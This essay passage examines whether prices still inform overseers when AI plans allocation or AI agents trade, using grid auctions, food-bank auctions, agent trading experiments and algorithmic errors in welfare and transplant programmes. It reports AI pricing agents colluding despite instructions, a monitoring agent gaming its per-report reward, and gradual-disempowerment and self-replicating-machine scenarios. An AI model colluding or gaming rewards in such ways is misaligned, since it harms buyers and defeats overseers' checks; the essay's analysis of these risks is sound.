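Power companies at risk of default had already complained about the price. On 4 March the monitor called for the charges to be reversed, an unusual step according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texas watchdog says grid operator made $16-billion error* (2021). A week later the monitor acknowledged that many futures contracts had since settled at the inflated prices, which made a correction harder. The commission did not order the repricing.

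Using the offers, an outsider identified the error and estimated its size within about two weeks. But the power to reverse the charges lay with the commission that had ordered the high price. As in the moleskin case, the person who found the mistake could not make the authority act.

### Start-up costs and side payments

Suppose the southern plant also costs $1,000 to start, and customers need it for only one hour. At $50 per MWh it earns $2,000 for its 40 MWh, which covers its running costs but not the $1,000. If the plant can produce 100 MW, the owner could break even at $60, but only by running at full output, and customers need just 40 MW. No single price per MWh can serve as a supporting price, because none would make the owner willing both to start the plant and to stop at 40 MW. The two rented rooms had no supporting price for the same reason.

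Operators usually decide first which plants to switch on, then compute output and prices with those decisions fixed, as *PowerMarketJax* (2026) describes. The start-up cost is then the same whether the plant makes 40 MWh or 41, so the price does not include it. The operator pays the owner the missing $1,000 separately. These side payments, known as uplift, are in effect personal prices, and someone who looks only at the $50 price will not see them.

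PJM's uplift rose from about $270 million in 2024 to $765 million in 2025, with more than half of the 2025 total in January. The 2025 total was only about 1% of the money PJM billed, but two generating units at one power station, Chalk Point, received $171 million of it, or 22%. According to Electric Energy Online, a FERC rule requires grid operators to publish the uplift each plant receives and the reason for every plant they switch on themselves. This makes payments like Chalk Point's easier to question, but publication doesn't guarantee a change. PJM's market monitor has recommended since 2018 that PJM stop paying uplift to plants that don't follow its instructions, and PJM has not adopted the recommendation.

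### Is a power auction a form of planning?

Pirrong, on Streetwise Professor, thinks these auctions resemble Lange and Lerner's market socialism "in crucial ways". He also compares them to economist Léon Walras's imaginary auctioneer, who calls out prices and adjusts them until supply equals demand. The main difference is where the figures come from. Lange's managers follow a rule for state-owned plants, while the owner of a power station risks its own money on its offer. An owner that asks too much may lose the business to a rival, and one that asks less than its fuel costs may lose money on every megawatt-hour. New companies can also build plants.

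Believers in free markets disagree about how much this difference matters. A critic on MasterResource challenged Lynne Kiesling, the economist who writes the newsletter Knowledge Problem, to apply Hayek's argument to what the critic calls a centrally planned wholesale market. FERC commissioner Mark Christie called the grid markets "administrative constructs". Knowledge Problem's *What Makes A Market A Market?* replies that people construct all markets to some degree. That seems right, and some parts of the grid markets are much more constructed than others.

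PJM's capacity auctions, for example, pay owners to have power plants available in a future year. The owners make offers, but no customer bids for reliability, so PJM draws the demand curve itself. Knowledge Problem's *An attempt to remedy the consequences of a distortionary policy* calls such curves rough estimates at best. The choice of curve can greatly affect the cost. The auction for 2027/2028 cost $16.4 billion with a price limit that PJM had agreed with Pennsylvania's governor. It would have cost $26.3 billion with PJM's unrestricted curve, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

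Outsiders have a harder time checking this part of the market. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, report that their team spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how many plants it needs. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They sell their reconstruction to clients, so they have a commercial interest in the finding. The monitor puts most of the blame on data centres, whose existing and forecast demand added $23.1 billion to the cost of three auctions. Customers don't bid in these auctions, so their bids can't settle the disagreement.

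### AI in grid scheduling

Grid operators use AI mainly to help with forecasts and calculations. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), listed uses such as planning outages and checking whether plants follow instructions, and said, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports that individual companies are already saving money, including $20 million from better scheduling of power plants.

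Deciding which plants to switch on is the hardest part of the calculation, and AI can speed it up by learning from earlier solutions. Argonne's *Artificial intelligence for improved grid operations and planning* describes a method about 12 times faster than conventional ones. Researchers tested an early version at the grid operator for the Midwest. An ordinary program can still compute the prices afterwards, which keeps the AI out of the price calculation, but those prices could fail to reveal a bad decision by the AI. If the AI switched on a plant nobody needed, the price might stay at $50 while uplift rose by $1,000. The mistake would then be easier to find in the published uplift payments than in the price.

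AI can also help overseers. ERCOT found that bad input data caused most odd prices in its real-time market, and that some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a tool under development that compares inputs with prices to find such errors sooner. In another case, a simple scheduling program that Tang wrote and describes in *Operations Research Meets AI* (2026) exposed an error in a widely available package, which had wrongly rejected one of the program's schedules as impossible. Tang traced the error to a typing mistake in a 2020 research paper whose formula the package used.

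Tang could find the error because he had a schedule from a different program and could read the package's formulas. Overseers of commercial AI tools may have no second schedule and no access to the formulas. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden 2026) reports an expert's view that most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards which information an AI system had used, how it had acted on it, or why.

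### The queue for donated food

Feeding America passes food from manufacturers and shops to about 210 regional food banks. Until 2005 it used a queue, in which a food bank's place depended on how much food it had received compared with the number of poor people in its area. When its turn came, it had four to six hours to accept or refuse a truckload, and a refusal counted against it as if it had taken the food.

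The queue allocated food by weight almost exactly in proportion to need. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast 2017) found that a food bank with 1% more need received 1.01% more food. But the queue treated a pound of potatoes and a pound of pasta as equal, so an auditor who checked the weights could not have told whether a food bank was offered the kinds of food it needed. Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of what the food banks received and knew little about the rest, so it offered potatoes to the food bank in Idaho, which already had a warehouse full of them.

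Prendergast, an economist at the University of Chicago, served on the committee that designed a replacement. Many food bank directors distrusted markets. One committee member, John Arnold, told him, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." The directors worried that if food banks paid in dollars, those with rich donors would get the best food.

The committee therefore created a currency called shares, which food banks can spend only on food in the system. Feeding America hands out shares according to need. Twice each weekday, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads, and each load goes to the highest bidder, which pays what it bid. Each night Feeding America gives the spent shares back to all the food banks, again according to need. If they spend 10,000 shares in a day, a food bank with 2% of the total need gets 200 of them. To keep prices steady, Feeding America issues more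 shares when the supply of food grows. Food banks can save shares and sell their own surplus food to other food banks.

Bids can also be negative. A food bank can ask for up to 2,000 shares to take a load that nobody wants, such as fizzy drinks. Food banks took about 5% of loads at negative prices in 2010 and 2011.

### What the bids revealed

Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce in Feeding America's auctions. Nappies and pasta were also expensive. These ratios differed from those in a supermarket because they reflected what food banks still lacked after counting the food they got elsewhere. Many had so much fresh produce that another pound was worth almost nothing to them. Nobody at Feeding America had known these ratios before the auctions began.

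Food banks with plenty of food bought less of the expensive kinds and often left shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Food banks that mostly bought cheap food received 66% more of it than under the old system, and 10% more of the expensive kinds. Much of the benefit came from temporary adjustments, such as a food bank buying less milk in a month when its fridges were full.

A later study, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2022), estimated that reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks also saved $16 million a year by choosing loads closer to home. Donations rose by more than 100 million pounds, but every food bank changed systems at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of that rise the auction caused. Directors placed the bids, so the bids reflect what hungry people want only as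 far as the directors know it.

The committee added several protections for small food banks, which might have only a few staff and no use for a whole truckload.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Use up to 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest-free credit | To let smaller food banks bid for the most expensive loads | About 11% of winning bids from 2008 |
| Joint bids | To let several food banks split a truckload | 1.2% to 2% of winning bids |
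| Bidding by Feeding America's staff | To help directors who found auctions intimidating | Only while directors were on holiday |
| Fairness committee | To hear appeals for more shares | No appeals, so it never met |

An unused appeals committee could mean that people were satisfied or that they saw no point in complaining. The allocation supports the first explanation, because small food banks got 72% more food per client than large ones, with little nutritional loss. Arnold also became one of the system's strongest supporters.

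The reform also weakens an earlier objection to giving managers an allowance to spend. Directors don't own their shares, but they have a reason to bid carefully, because shares they waste on unwanted yogurt can't buy cereal for their clients. A factory manager with an allowance for steel may care less about the people who end up using the steel. The system also lacks the discipline of losses, because directors receive new shares every night based on need, even if they bid badly.

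Prendergast thinks the reform worked partly because food arrives every day and the food banks expect to keep taking part, so a bidder who finds nothing useful today can wait. He doesn't regard it as "a victory for markets per se". A planner allocating a single port or steelworks would not have the advantage of bidders who can wait.

### How much depends on the bids

Overseers learned the most where the figures came from people who stood to gain or lose from the result. A monitor could use power station owners' offers to separate the effects of fuel costs from those of market power, and food banks' bids revealed a mistake that the old measure had hidden. Where PJM supplied the demand figures itself, analysts needed six months to build a check. In Texas an official order replaced the price, but the owners' offers still existed and were inconsistent with the order.

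Central algorithms can therefore coexist with oversight information, but neither case shows that this information would remain if an AI planner estimated bids instead of asking for them. Suppose the planner put the southern plant's cost at $50 when the true figure was $30. It could still publish prices of $20 and $50, and they would match its schedule. The published gap would be $30 instead of $10, so a bigger line would look three times as valuable as it was. Today the owner can reveal the lower cost by making a lower offer, and has a reason to do so if a rival might otherwise win the sale.

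A monitor could try to estimate the plant's cost independently, but it would need to know the price of gas. PJM's monitor can take that price from a market that PJM does not run. If the AI planner allocated gas as well as electricity, the monitor would have to use the planner's own figure.

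## Markets in which AI agents buy, sell and set prices

A country that rejects an AI planner may still end up with AI doing most of its buying and selling. Markets would set its prices, but those prices would be less useful to overseers if they no longer came from many independent decisions.

Many people already take financial advice from AI. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 56% of UK adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year. Of those, 37%, or about a fifth of all UK adults, had used it for investment research and recommendations. Some companies also let software bargain for them, as Walmart does with its suppliers.

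### Agents that misread their owners

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider AI agents that shop for people. Nobody can tell an agent in advance what they would want in every situation, so agents will sometimes buy the wrong things. The owner then gets a worse set of goods, much as if she had made the mistake herself. The mistakes can also affect everyone else, because the agents' purchases make up demand, and prices may stop reflecting how much people want one good compared with another.

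According to Hadfield and Koh, a market prevents this if it is large enough that each consumer has little effect on the price, and if the agents' mistakes are independent of each other and average zero.

Suppose 1,000 agents each estimate what a heater is worth to their owner, with errors that have a standard deviation of $10. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average error has a standard deviation of 10/√1,000, or about $0.30. If all the agents are copies of one model that overestimates the value by $10, the errors don't cancel, and the average error stays $10 however many copies there are.

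The effect on the price depends on supply. Suppose 500 heaters are for sale, and their true value to the 1,000 owners is spread evenly between $50 and $150. The price that sells exactly 500 is about $100. If the agents' errors are independent, that price stays roughly the same, but about 40 people who value a heater at more than $100 will go without one while 40 others buy in their place. If every agent overestimates the value by $10, the right 500 people get heaters, but the price rises to $110. A factory that can make more heaters for $105 each will then expand, and an overseer who checks its accounts will find a profit, even though the next buyer values a heater at slightly less than $100.

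Real agents probably fall between these extremes. If there are n agents, each with errors of standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average error is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With 1,000 agents, a σ of $10 and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about $3.20. Ten independent agents would give about the same figure. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the figure cannot fall below σ√ρ. If three companies' models each served a third of the buyers, and each model had an independent error, the figure would be about $5.80.

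There is some evidence that AI agents share errors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Allouah and colleagues found that AI shopping agents had systematic biases and that their choices depended strongly on the underlying model. In *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues argue that agreement among copies of one agent should count as a single source. Hadfield and Koh write that a third party might manipulate the agents' choices. If a seller finds a product description that gets one copy of a model to buy, it will probably work on all the other copies too.

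Errors may also depend on who owns the agent. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that people differ widely in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue their aims. Prices already give more weight to the wants of the rich. If agents did most of the buying, prices might also reflect the wants of people with high machine fluency more accurately than those of other people.

### Experiments with agents that trade

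In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let copies of its model Claude trade their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the agents then posted listings and haggled without further human involvement. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The company ran the market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of these three runs, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

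The choice of model affected prices. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same owner and buyer. Someone who saw only the two prices might have attributed the 70% increase to higher demand for old bikes.

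People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's deals 4.05. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and people might watch their agents more carefully when more money is at stake.

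A follow-up experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured how well agents understood their owners. Employees each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and ranked ten books. The agents put two books in the same order as their owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues report that the 201 participants ended up with books scoring 0.55 on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Imprecise knowledge of people's preferences caused 85% of the shortfall, much more than bad trading did.

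These figures confirm that agents misread people, but how much that would distort prices depends on whether the agents erred in the same direction. If they overrated crime novels for some readers and underrated them for others, overall demand would stay about right, but if Claude tended to assume that everyone likes crime novels, the genre would look more popular than it was.

Erdogan and colleagues tested ten leading models in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent named one price and could not revise it. A program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. When the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, those running on Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains. When they knew everyone's exact values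 and costs, they achieved 64.1%. The share fell from 97.4% to 62.1% for agents running on Grok 4.7.

The program still paired the right buyers and sellers, but the agents asked for too much. Suppose a buyer values a machine at $100 and a seller can make it for $40. If neither agent knows the other side's figure, the buyer's might bid $80 and the seller's might ask for $60, so they can trade. If both agents know both figures, the buyer's might bid $45 and the seller's might ask for $95. They then miss a trade that would have created $60 of value, and an overseer sees no sale or price.

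This complicates the case for publishing as much as possible, because traders' agents can read whatever overseers can. Still, the effect depends on the setting. When pairs of agents could talk and trade ten kinds of goods, exact information improved the results for nine of the ten models because it helped them find good trades. The auctions also gave agents only one attempt, while an agent in a real market could lower its price after failing to sell.

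Payments between agents can also be a poor guide to quality. In *Diagon* (2026), a test market where AI agents paid each other for work, the surplus per completed task was 1.58 times as high as when each agent did its own work. The paying agents could recognise excellent results and obvious failures. But for work that scored above zero and below half marks, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16, so an overseer would have learned little about the quality of that work from the payments.

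*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) describes a betting market with three copies of Claude Opus 4.8. One copy always received the correct signal, while the others received signals that were wrong 10% and 25% of the time. After 40 rounds, the best-informed copy had almost all the money in at least four of the five runs. The odds in such a market may be very accurate, but they reflect one agent's opinion, and the other agents have too little money to correct them if that agent starts making mistakes.

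In Qian's other experiment, 20 copies repeatedly chose among 16 positions with different payouts, and they bunched together in all 72 runs. This isn't strong evidence of shared errors, because the agents knew the payouts and earned a bonus for standing near each other, so people might have bunched too. More worrying, when two positions were about equally attractive, chance determined which one almost the whole group chose. If buyers behaved like this, a price might change a lot even when what people wanted hadn't changed.

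### Software that learns to keep prices high

Sellers' software can distort prices even if buyers know exactly what they want. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues published simulations in which a few sellers used pricing programs that learned by trial and error. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. When a rival cut its price, they cut theirs too, then gradually returned to the high price.

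A petrol example shows why this can pay. Two stations buy fuel at €1.50 a litre, sell it at €1.70 and split sales of 1,000 litres a day equally, so each earns €100 a day. If one cuts its price to €1.65 and wins every customer, it earns €150 that day. But if the other then starts a price war and both charge €1.52 for five days, each earns only €10 a day. Compared with staying at €1.70, the station that cut its price gained €50 on the first day and lost €450 over the next five. After a few such price wars, a pricing program will learn to stay at €1.70.

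Some evidence comes from real petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2024), whose work Hadfield and Koh cite, found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both adopted the software. Stations did not announce that they were using it, so the researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Some of those inferences may be wrong. Stations that adopt the software may also differ from others in ways that affect their margins, although the researchers tried to allow for this.

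Language models can behave similarly. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Riemer and others in which reasoning models colluded in pricing games even when instructed not to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports collusion among groups of Claude agents.

Researchers disagree about why programs learn to set high prices. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Abada and Lambin, who suggest that the programs experiment too little to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Forcing them to try more prices brought prices closer to the competitive level. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found something similar in simulated share trading, where bad luck after an aggressive trade could teach a program to avoid such trades permanently. Investigators of an ordinary cartel can look for meetings and messages, but if high prices result from poor learning,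 there may be no agreement to find.

A collusive price still gives overseers some information. If fuel sells at €1.70, they know that every buyer thought it was worth at least that much, and they can see the price respond when crude oil becomes more expensive. If fuel has its own wholesale market, they can also calculate the 20-cent margin, much as PJM's monitor compares power station owners' offers with the price of gas.

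But they can't tell from the price alone whether the margin comes from high rents, a local shortage or software that has learned not to compete. The collusive price can also hide waste. A badly run station with costs of €1.65 a litre makes 5 cents a litre at that price, so its accounts look healthy. At €1.52 it would lose 13 cents, and its owner would have to find out why. Drivers who would have paid €1.60 make fewer trips, and no accounts record this. If wholesalers used similar software, the wholesale price would be too high as well, so the margin would look smaller than it really was.

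Courts can investigate how prices were set, even when the prices don't show it, but the process is slow. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed class actions against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software had let landlords collude to raise rents. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported in November that a federal court in Tennessee had approved the settlements. According to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official settlement website, the settlements cover people who paid rent at properties licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled agreed to change their business practices but denied wrongdoing.

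Tenants could see their rents throughout those seven years. The settlements give them money, but the court did not decide whether the software had raised rents, so neither renters nor regulators have a ruling they can apply elsewhere. Other cases may produce one. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states disputes RealPage's argument that its settlement with the federal government ends their case. A jury trial in the District of Columbia's lawsuit was set for 29 March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

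### Prices that reflect what AI systems want

Prices could also become less useful to people even without mistakes or collusion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy mostly serves human wants because it depends on people as customers and workers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product, and about 60% of gross domestic product goes to pay for labour. People earn money by doing useful work and spend it on what they want, which businesses compete to provide.

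AI could weaken people's influence over markets. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages fall and people have less to spend. Businesses may also let AI choose suppliers, investments and staff, because those that wait for human approval fall behind their competitors. Strikes have less effect when employers can use AI instead, and boycotts have less effect when human customers account for a small part of sales. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

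If AI businesses used most of the electricity, it would be harder to infer household needs from its price. Suppose households use 70 units of power and AI businesses use 30. If a cold winter raises household use by 10%, total demand rises by 7%, which the price will probably reflect. If AI businesses grow to use 900 units while households still use 70, the same winter raises total demand by only 0.7%. The price would still be public and cost as much to fake as before, but an overseer could learn almost nothing from it about whether people are cold.

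The argument depends on who owns the AI businesses. If millions of people receive the profits through shares or taxes, human spending need not fall when wages do. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people prosperous, but expect them to lose influence anyway because AI systems would make more of the decisions and some might in effect own themselves. This loss of influence seems plausible if owners collect dividends and never ask what their companies are doing, but less so if they keep giving instructions and can enforce them.

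Hadfield and Koh report a more extreme result from a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. A few "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and nobody can reliably tell them from machines that work properly. Buyers therefore can't pay less for a mutant, so prices don't stop mutants from spreading. In every stable outcome, they spread until machines only produce more machines and people consume nothing.

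The mechanism is compound growth. Suppose one machine in a thousand is a mutant, and the number of mutants grows by 10% a year while the number of ordinary machines stays constant. After about 73 years, there are as many mutants as ordinary machines. For most of that time, an overseer would see a growing industry with steady sales. But this result depends on nobody being able to identify mutants. If an inspector could spot them reliably, buyers would refuse them or pay less, and the price of machines would again help direct resources to people.

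### How AI traders could improve prices

Human buyers make shared mistakes too, since they follow fashions and see the same advertisements. They also give sellers little information. Someone buying a laptop might compare three models and pick one, which reveals little about what she would pay for longer battery life. An agent could compare three hundred and make an offer for each. In a paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, Shahidi and Rusak argue that agents make it easier to find out people's preferences, enforce contracts and check identities, although they also expect agents to create new frictions. Easier bidding would help most with goods that are valuable only together, such as the two rooms Ann needed for her workshop.

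Hadfield and Koh expect agents to strengthen competition because they can search more easily and may know more about the available products. If a thousand drivers' agents check every petrol station within ten kilometres, a station that charges €1.70 a litre will quickly lose customers to one that charges €1.65. Such fast switching makes a price cut more tempting, but it also lets rivals' software detect the cut sooner, so better search alone may not end collusion.

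Being able to search more options also helps less when agents misunderstand the people they represent. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2025 model by Liang in which AI "clones" look for a partner on someone's behalf. Each clone can search through an unlimited number of candidates but represents its owner slightly inaccurately. When enough characteristics matter, the small errors add up, and people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. The model applies more directly to matches without prices, such as hiring or dating, than to buying petrol.

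An agent can help its owner by making the price less informative. Suppose a monopolist charges $60 for software that is worth $80 to each customer. If the customers' agents all refuse to recommend it above $40, the monopolist may have to lower the price. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which AI recommendations push a monopolist's price down in this way, and another by Dai and Koh in which AI buyers' distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off overall. The customers gain, but an overseer who assumes the agents' refusals reflect what the software is worth to customers will underestimate how much they want it.

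AI agents have done well in some experiments. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played trading games with different kinds of AI help. Groups gained the most when an AI negotiated on its own, even though participants preferred one that only advised them. The independent agents also increased the gains of people who traded without AI by 21.6%, because they made better offers. Advice helped less because people often changed or ignored it.

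Some evidence also suggests that AI makes share prices respond faster to news. Chen and colleagues cite research by Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that the language model GPT-4 could predict a company's share returns from news about it, but that its predictions became less useful as more people adopted such models. This decline would be expected if AI traders were acting on news sooner, leaving less of the price change to predict. A faster response helps overseers only if the traders interpret the news correctly, and errors the traders share would also reach prices faster.

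Chen and colleagues think better trading rules could help, and tested some in simulated markets for bets on when datasets would be released. Grouping trades into batches at a single price, which makes speed matter less, turned slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into a gain of 9.2. In a smaller test where Claude agents read the news, batch trading did not protect slow traders. When the market paid a monitoring agent for every report it filed, the agent kept filing the same evidence, and the average number of wrongly settled bets per simulated market rose from 0.80 to 2.22.

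## Detecting allocation errors without prices

Governments already allocate many things without prices, such as home care, welfare payments and organs for transplant. When an algorithm misallocates one of these, no price changes to reveal the mistake. These programmes are therefore a good test of Premise 4, which is that people without price information could not reliably find and correct a planner's mistakes. Other evidence can replace prices only if outsiders can see it, the planner doesn't control it, it is hard to fake, and somebody is required to act on it.

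### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to bad service. Exit means leaving for another supplier, and voice means complaining. A bakery that loses customers has to improve or shrink, but the baker may never learn why they left. Customers who complain can explain that the bread was stale, but complaining takes little effort and the baker can ignore it.

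A single AI planner would end exit for most goods because customers would have no other supplier. Hirschman's example of Nigeria's railway suggests that people might then complain more. The railway served its customers badly even though trucks competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service moved to trucks and stopped complaining, and the railway could afford to lose them because the state covered its losses. Without trucks, those customers would have had to stay and press for better trains.

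An economy with one planner would also keep its most demanding customers. Their complaints would help correct faults that affected everyone, but would be less help with faults that affected only a few people, especially if those people were poor or ill.

### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of paid home care disabled people received under Arkansas's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state then switched to an algorithm that sorted people into categories based on their survey answers. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that care for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat and dress, fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition had not changed.

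Ledgerwood and others sued, alleging that the average cut was 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Their lawyer, Kevin De Liban, says in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme lost hours. Officials replied that many others had gained hours and that the nurses' decisions had been arbitrary.

Some of the cuts were deliberate policy, but others were mistakes. According to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020), the software supplier had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. These people knew immediately that they had too little care, but neither they nor their visiting nurses, who blamed the computer, could tell whether the cause was a mistake or a policy. Appeals rarely helped. De Liban counted 196 people who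 had appealed at one point, of whom nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds.

The error emerged in federal court, when De Liban asked an expert who had helped design the algorithm to work through one plaintiff's assessment by hand. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation.

The state was not ordered to stop using the algorithm until May 2018, when a county judge ruled that it had not given the public adequate notice. He had to repeat the order a week later, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported. The ruling did not address whether the hours were right, so the state could adopt another system, and it did so in 2019. De Liban told The Markup that a new algorithm for deciding eligibility removed about 30% of the people who had previously qualified. Officials also cut off three people's care while their appeals were pending,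 and in 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle their lawsuit, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

A market price would probably not have revealed the mistake. If care cost $20 an hour, replacing Ledgerwood's missing 24 hours would have cost $480 a week, which few people on Medicaid can pay. He would have bought little or no extra care, so the price would not have risen to indicate a shortage.

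### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority used to score parents' applications for childcare allowance for the risk of errors. Officials investigated the parents it flagged. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), tens of thousands of people, mostly on low incomes, faced false accusations of fraud, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. The tax authority also kept a list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Until 2019 it used data from that list to train and test its risk models, so its past suspicions helped determine whom it suspected next.

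The model was only part of the problem, because officials decided to stop the payments. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that the finance ministry had run the benefits as a "mass process" and rarely looked at individual situations, even when a parent had made only an administrative mistake (DutchNews.nl, 2020).

People inside the tax authority had known for years. In 2017 its legal adviser Sandra Palmen wrote in a memo that stopping the benefits was illegal and that some parents should receive compensation. Her superiors discussed the memo but did nothing, and it became public only in 2020, after members of parliament asked questions, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). Renske Leijten, one of the two members who had campaigned hardest for the parents, said that ordinary civil servants had also given warnings (DutchNews.nl, *Renske Leijten*, 2020).

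Gogoll (2026) argues in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* that organisations lose such warnings because they have no equivalent of a price to combine what different employees know about harm. A programmer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but see this as a design choice rather than a privacy problem. If she does recognise the problem, her colleagues may not trust her judgement on matters outside her job. Gogoll concludes that a reporting channel or a review board alone cannot close the gap.

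His theory fits the Dutch memo poorly, because Palmen was a lawyer giving legal advice. She recognised the problem, explained it and had the standing to do so. Her warning, like the one about the rotting moleskins in the Soviet Union, reached people who had little reason to act on it.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Two months later, the prime minister's party won the most seats in the election and he stayed in office. The result shows how little an election can reveal about one programme, since each voter has a single vote to judge everything a government does. Parliament kept investigating and published a second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), more than three years after the resignation.

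Compensating the parents led to new errors. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the finance ministry paid at least €30,000 each to 20,000 or more parents who were not victims. That comes to at least €600 million. Officials had warned against these payments too. Pressure forced the ministry to correct its original mistake but did not help it identify which parents it had harmed.

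Prices would have been no help here, because an unlawful demand for repayment violates somebody's rights whatever childcare costs.

### Liver transplants in Britain

Since 2018 Britain's National Health Service has used an algorithm to rank patients when a liver from a deceased donor becomes available. The algorithm estimates how much longer each patient would live with the transplant than without it, counting only the next five years, and gives priority to those who would gain the most.

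A hypothetical example shows how this can disadvantage the young. A 30-year-old would live for 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one, a gain of 37 years. A 60-year-old would live for 1 year without a transplant and 8 with one, a gain of 7. But the algorithm counts only the first 5 years of survival, so it calculates a gain of 2 years for the younger patient and 4 for the older one.

Patients and liver specialists noticed the problem. In March 2023 doctors writing in *The Lancet* reported implausible results for patients with liver cancer, and that November the *Financial Times* described the effect on younger patients. By then the scheme had been running for more than five years. Its defenders point to fewer deaths on the waiting list, but critics were still pressing for a change in late 2024. The published scoring method helped the critics, because anyone who read it could see that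 the count stopped at five years.

An auction of livers would not have revealed this mistake. If the 30-year-old outbid the 60-year-old, an observer couldn't tell whether she had more years of life to gain or more money.

Using spending to measure need can even create allocation errors. The Markup describes an American tool, made by Optum, that used the cost of patients' past care to identify who needed extra care. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the tool underestimated Black patients' needs. Researchers found that removing the bias would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

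### Who had the means to object

These cases count against a strong version of premise 4, since people found serious errors without prices. But it took them years, and nobody knows how many similar errors went unnoticed. In each case, some people could also feel that something was wrong. If a planner sent steel to the wrong factory, there might be no one in Ledgerwood's position. The people at the factory that got the steel would be content, and those who went without a better bridge would not know they could have had one.

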